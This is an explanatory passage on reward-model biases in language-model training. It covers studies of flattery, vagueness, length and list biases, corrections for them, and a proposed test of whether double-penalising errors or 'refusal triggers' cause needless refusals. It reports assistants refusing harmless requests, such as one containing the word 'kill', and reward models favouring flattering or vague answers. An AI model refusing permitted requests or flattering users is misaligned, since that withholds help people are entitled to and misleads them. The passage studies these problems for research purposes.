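*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs both to find biases in reward models and to correct them. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three people judging each pair. The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs on average. The features correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a strong reward model's choices (0.36). Some of the error therefore came from patterns in the training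 data that the reward models had exaggerated or learned wrongly, and a trainer could correct it without overruling people's judgments.

To correct the models, the researchers took comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. After training on these examples, average disagreement fell to 32.5%, while overall performance on RewardBench barely changed. The average hides large differences between features:

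| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Technical language | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often than people did. The new examples put the unwanted feature only in rejected answers, so they could train the models to score it lower but not to match how much of it people want. A trainer should therefore measure people's preferences before deciding whether to push the model towards a feature or away from it.

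Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to list the attributes that should matter for each question, such as factuality and relevance, and to rewrite an answer to be better or worse on one of them. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties, which teaches the reward model to ignore differences in style when neither answer is relevant. With one 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8%, compared with 81.2% with ordinary training.

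They present this as removing spurious influences, but it also replaces part of the raters' weighting, because a language model selects which attributes count. If it leaves out a friendly tone, the reward model may learn to ignore something raters value. The method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) raises a similar issue, because it filters features such as length and style out of the information the reward model uses. This makes sense for the paper's example, a mathematical solution that gets longer without getting better, but not for a user who wants more background.

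### Can a flaw count twice?

Suppose the raters' choices imply a score of −2 for giving the wrong year, 0 for declining to answer and 1 for giving the right year. A trainer who believes that losses deserve extra weight then doubles every negative score. The wrong year now scores −4, and the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than declining rises from 67% to 80%. When the assistant's confidence is between those two levels, it will decline questions that the raters would have wanted it to answer.

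This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no published study seems to have tested it. It depends on how the trainer applies the penalty. Adding the scores from Kalai and colleagues' rule, with its penalty of 3, gives totals of −5, 0 and 2. The threshold is then 71%, between the raters' 67% and the rule's 75%. Multiplying the raters' penalty by 3 instead raises the threshold to 86%. If raters missed many of the errors, the reward model may have learned too small a penalty, and increasing it would bring the assistant closer to what the raters want.

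Needless refusals can also have other causes. Lambert describes models from 2023 that refused harmless requests because of single words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. He says that blaming the training method is inaccurate, and that the accepted remedy is to change the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that strengthening safety training can increase refusals of prompts that only look harmful. Double counting could contribute to this, but so could a failure to distinguish these prompts from harmful ones.

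*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives evidence for the second explanation. The researchers removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training prompts and called what remained refusal triggers. The harmless prompts that the model refused were closer to these triggers in its internal representations than the ones it answered. The model seems to have learned to refuse ordinary wording that happened to appear in harmful requests, and this can happen without a second penalty.

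Two results also show that stronger training against harm doesn't have to cause more refusals. When Srivastava and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of several answers, it selected fewer harmful ones than ordinary reward models, with a similar refusal rate on harmless prompts. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the extra penalty in their experiment, the assistant became more evasive. Neither study measured whether raters had already given flaws extra weight, so neither directly tests double counting.

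*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a remedy that, on harmless prompts, averages a score for helpfulness with an AI judge's score for not refusing. This could work for either cause, so a fall in refusals wouldn't show what had caused them.

Researchers could test the two explanations directly by training four assistants, two on the raters' original choices and two on choices adjusted to remove the extra weight on flaws, with a doubled penalty for one assistant in each pair. If double counting is the problem, the assistant that gets extra weight from both the original choices and the doubled penalty should refuse the most, mainly on questions where it is unsure of the answer. If refusal triggers are the problem, all four should refuse harmless questions with alarming wording, including ones they could easily answer.
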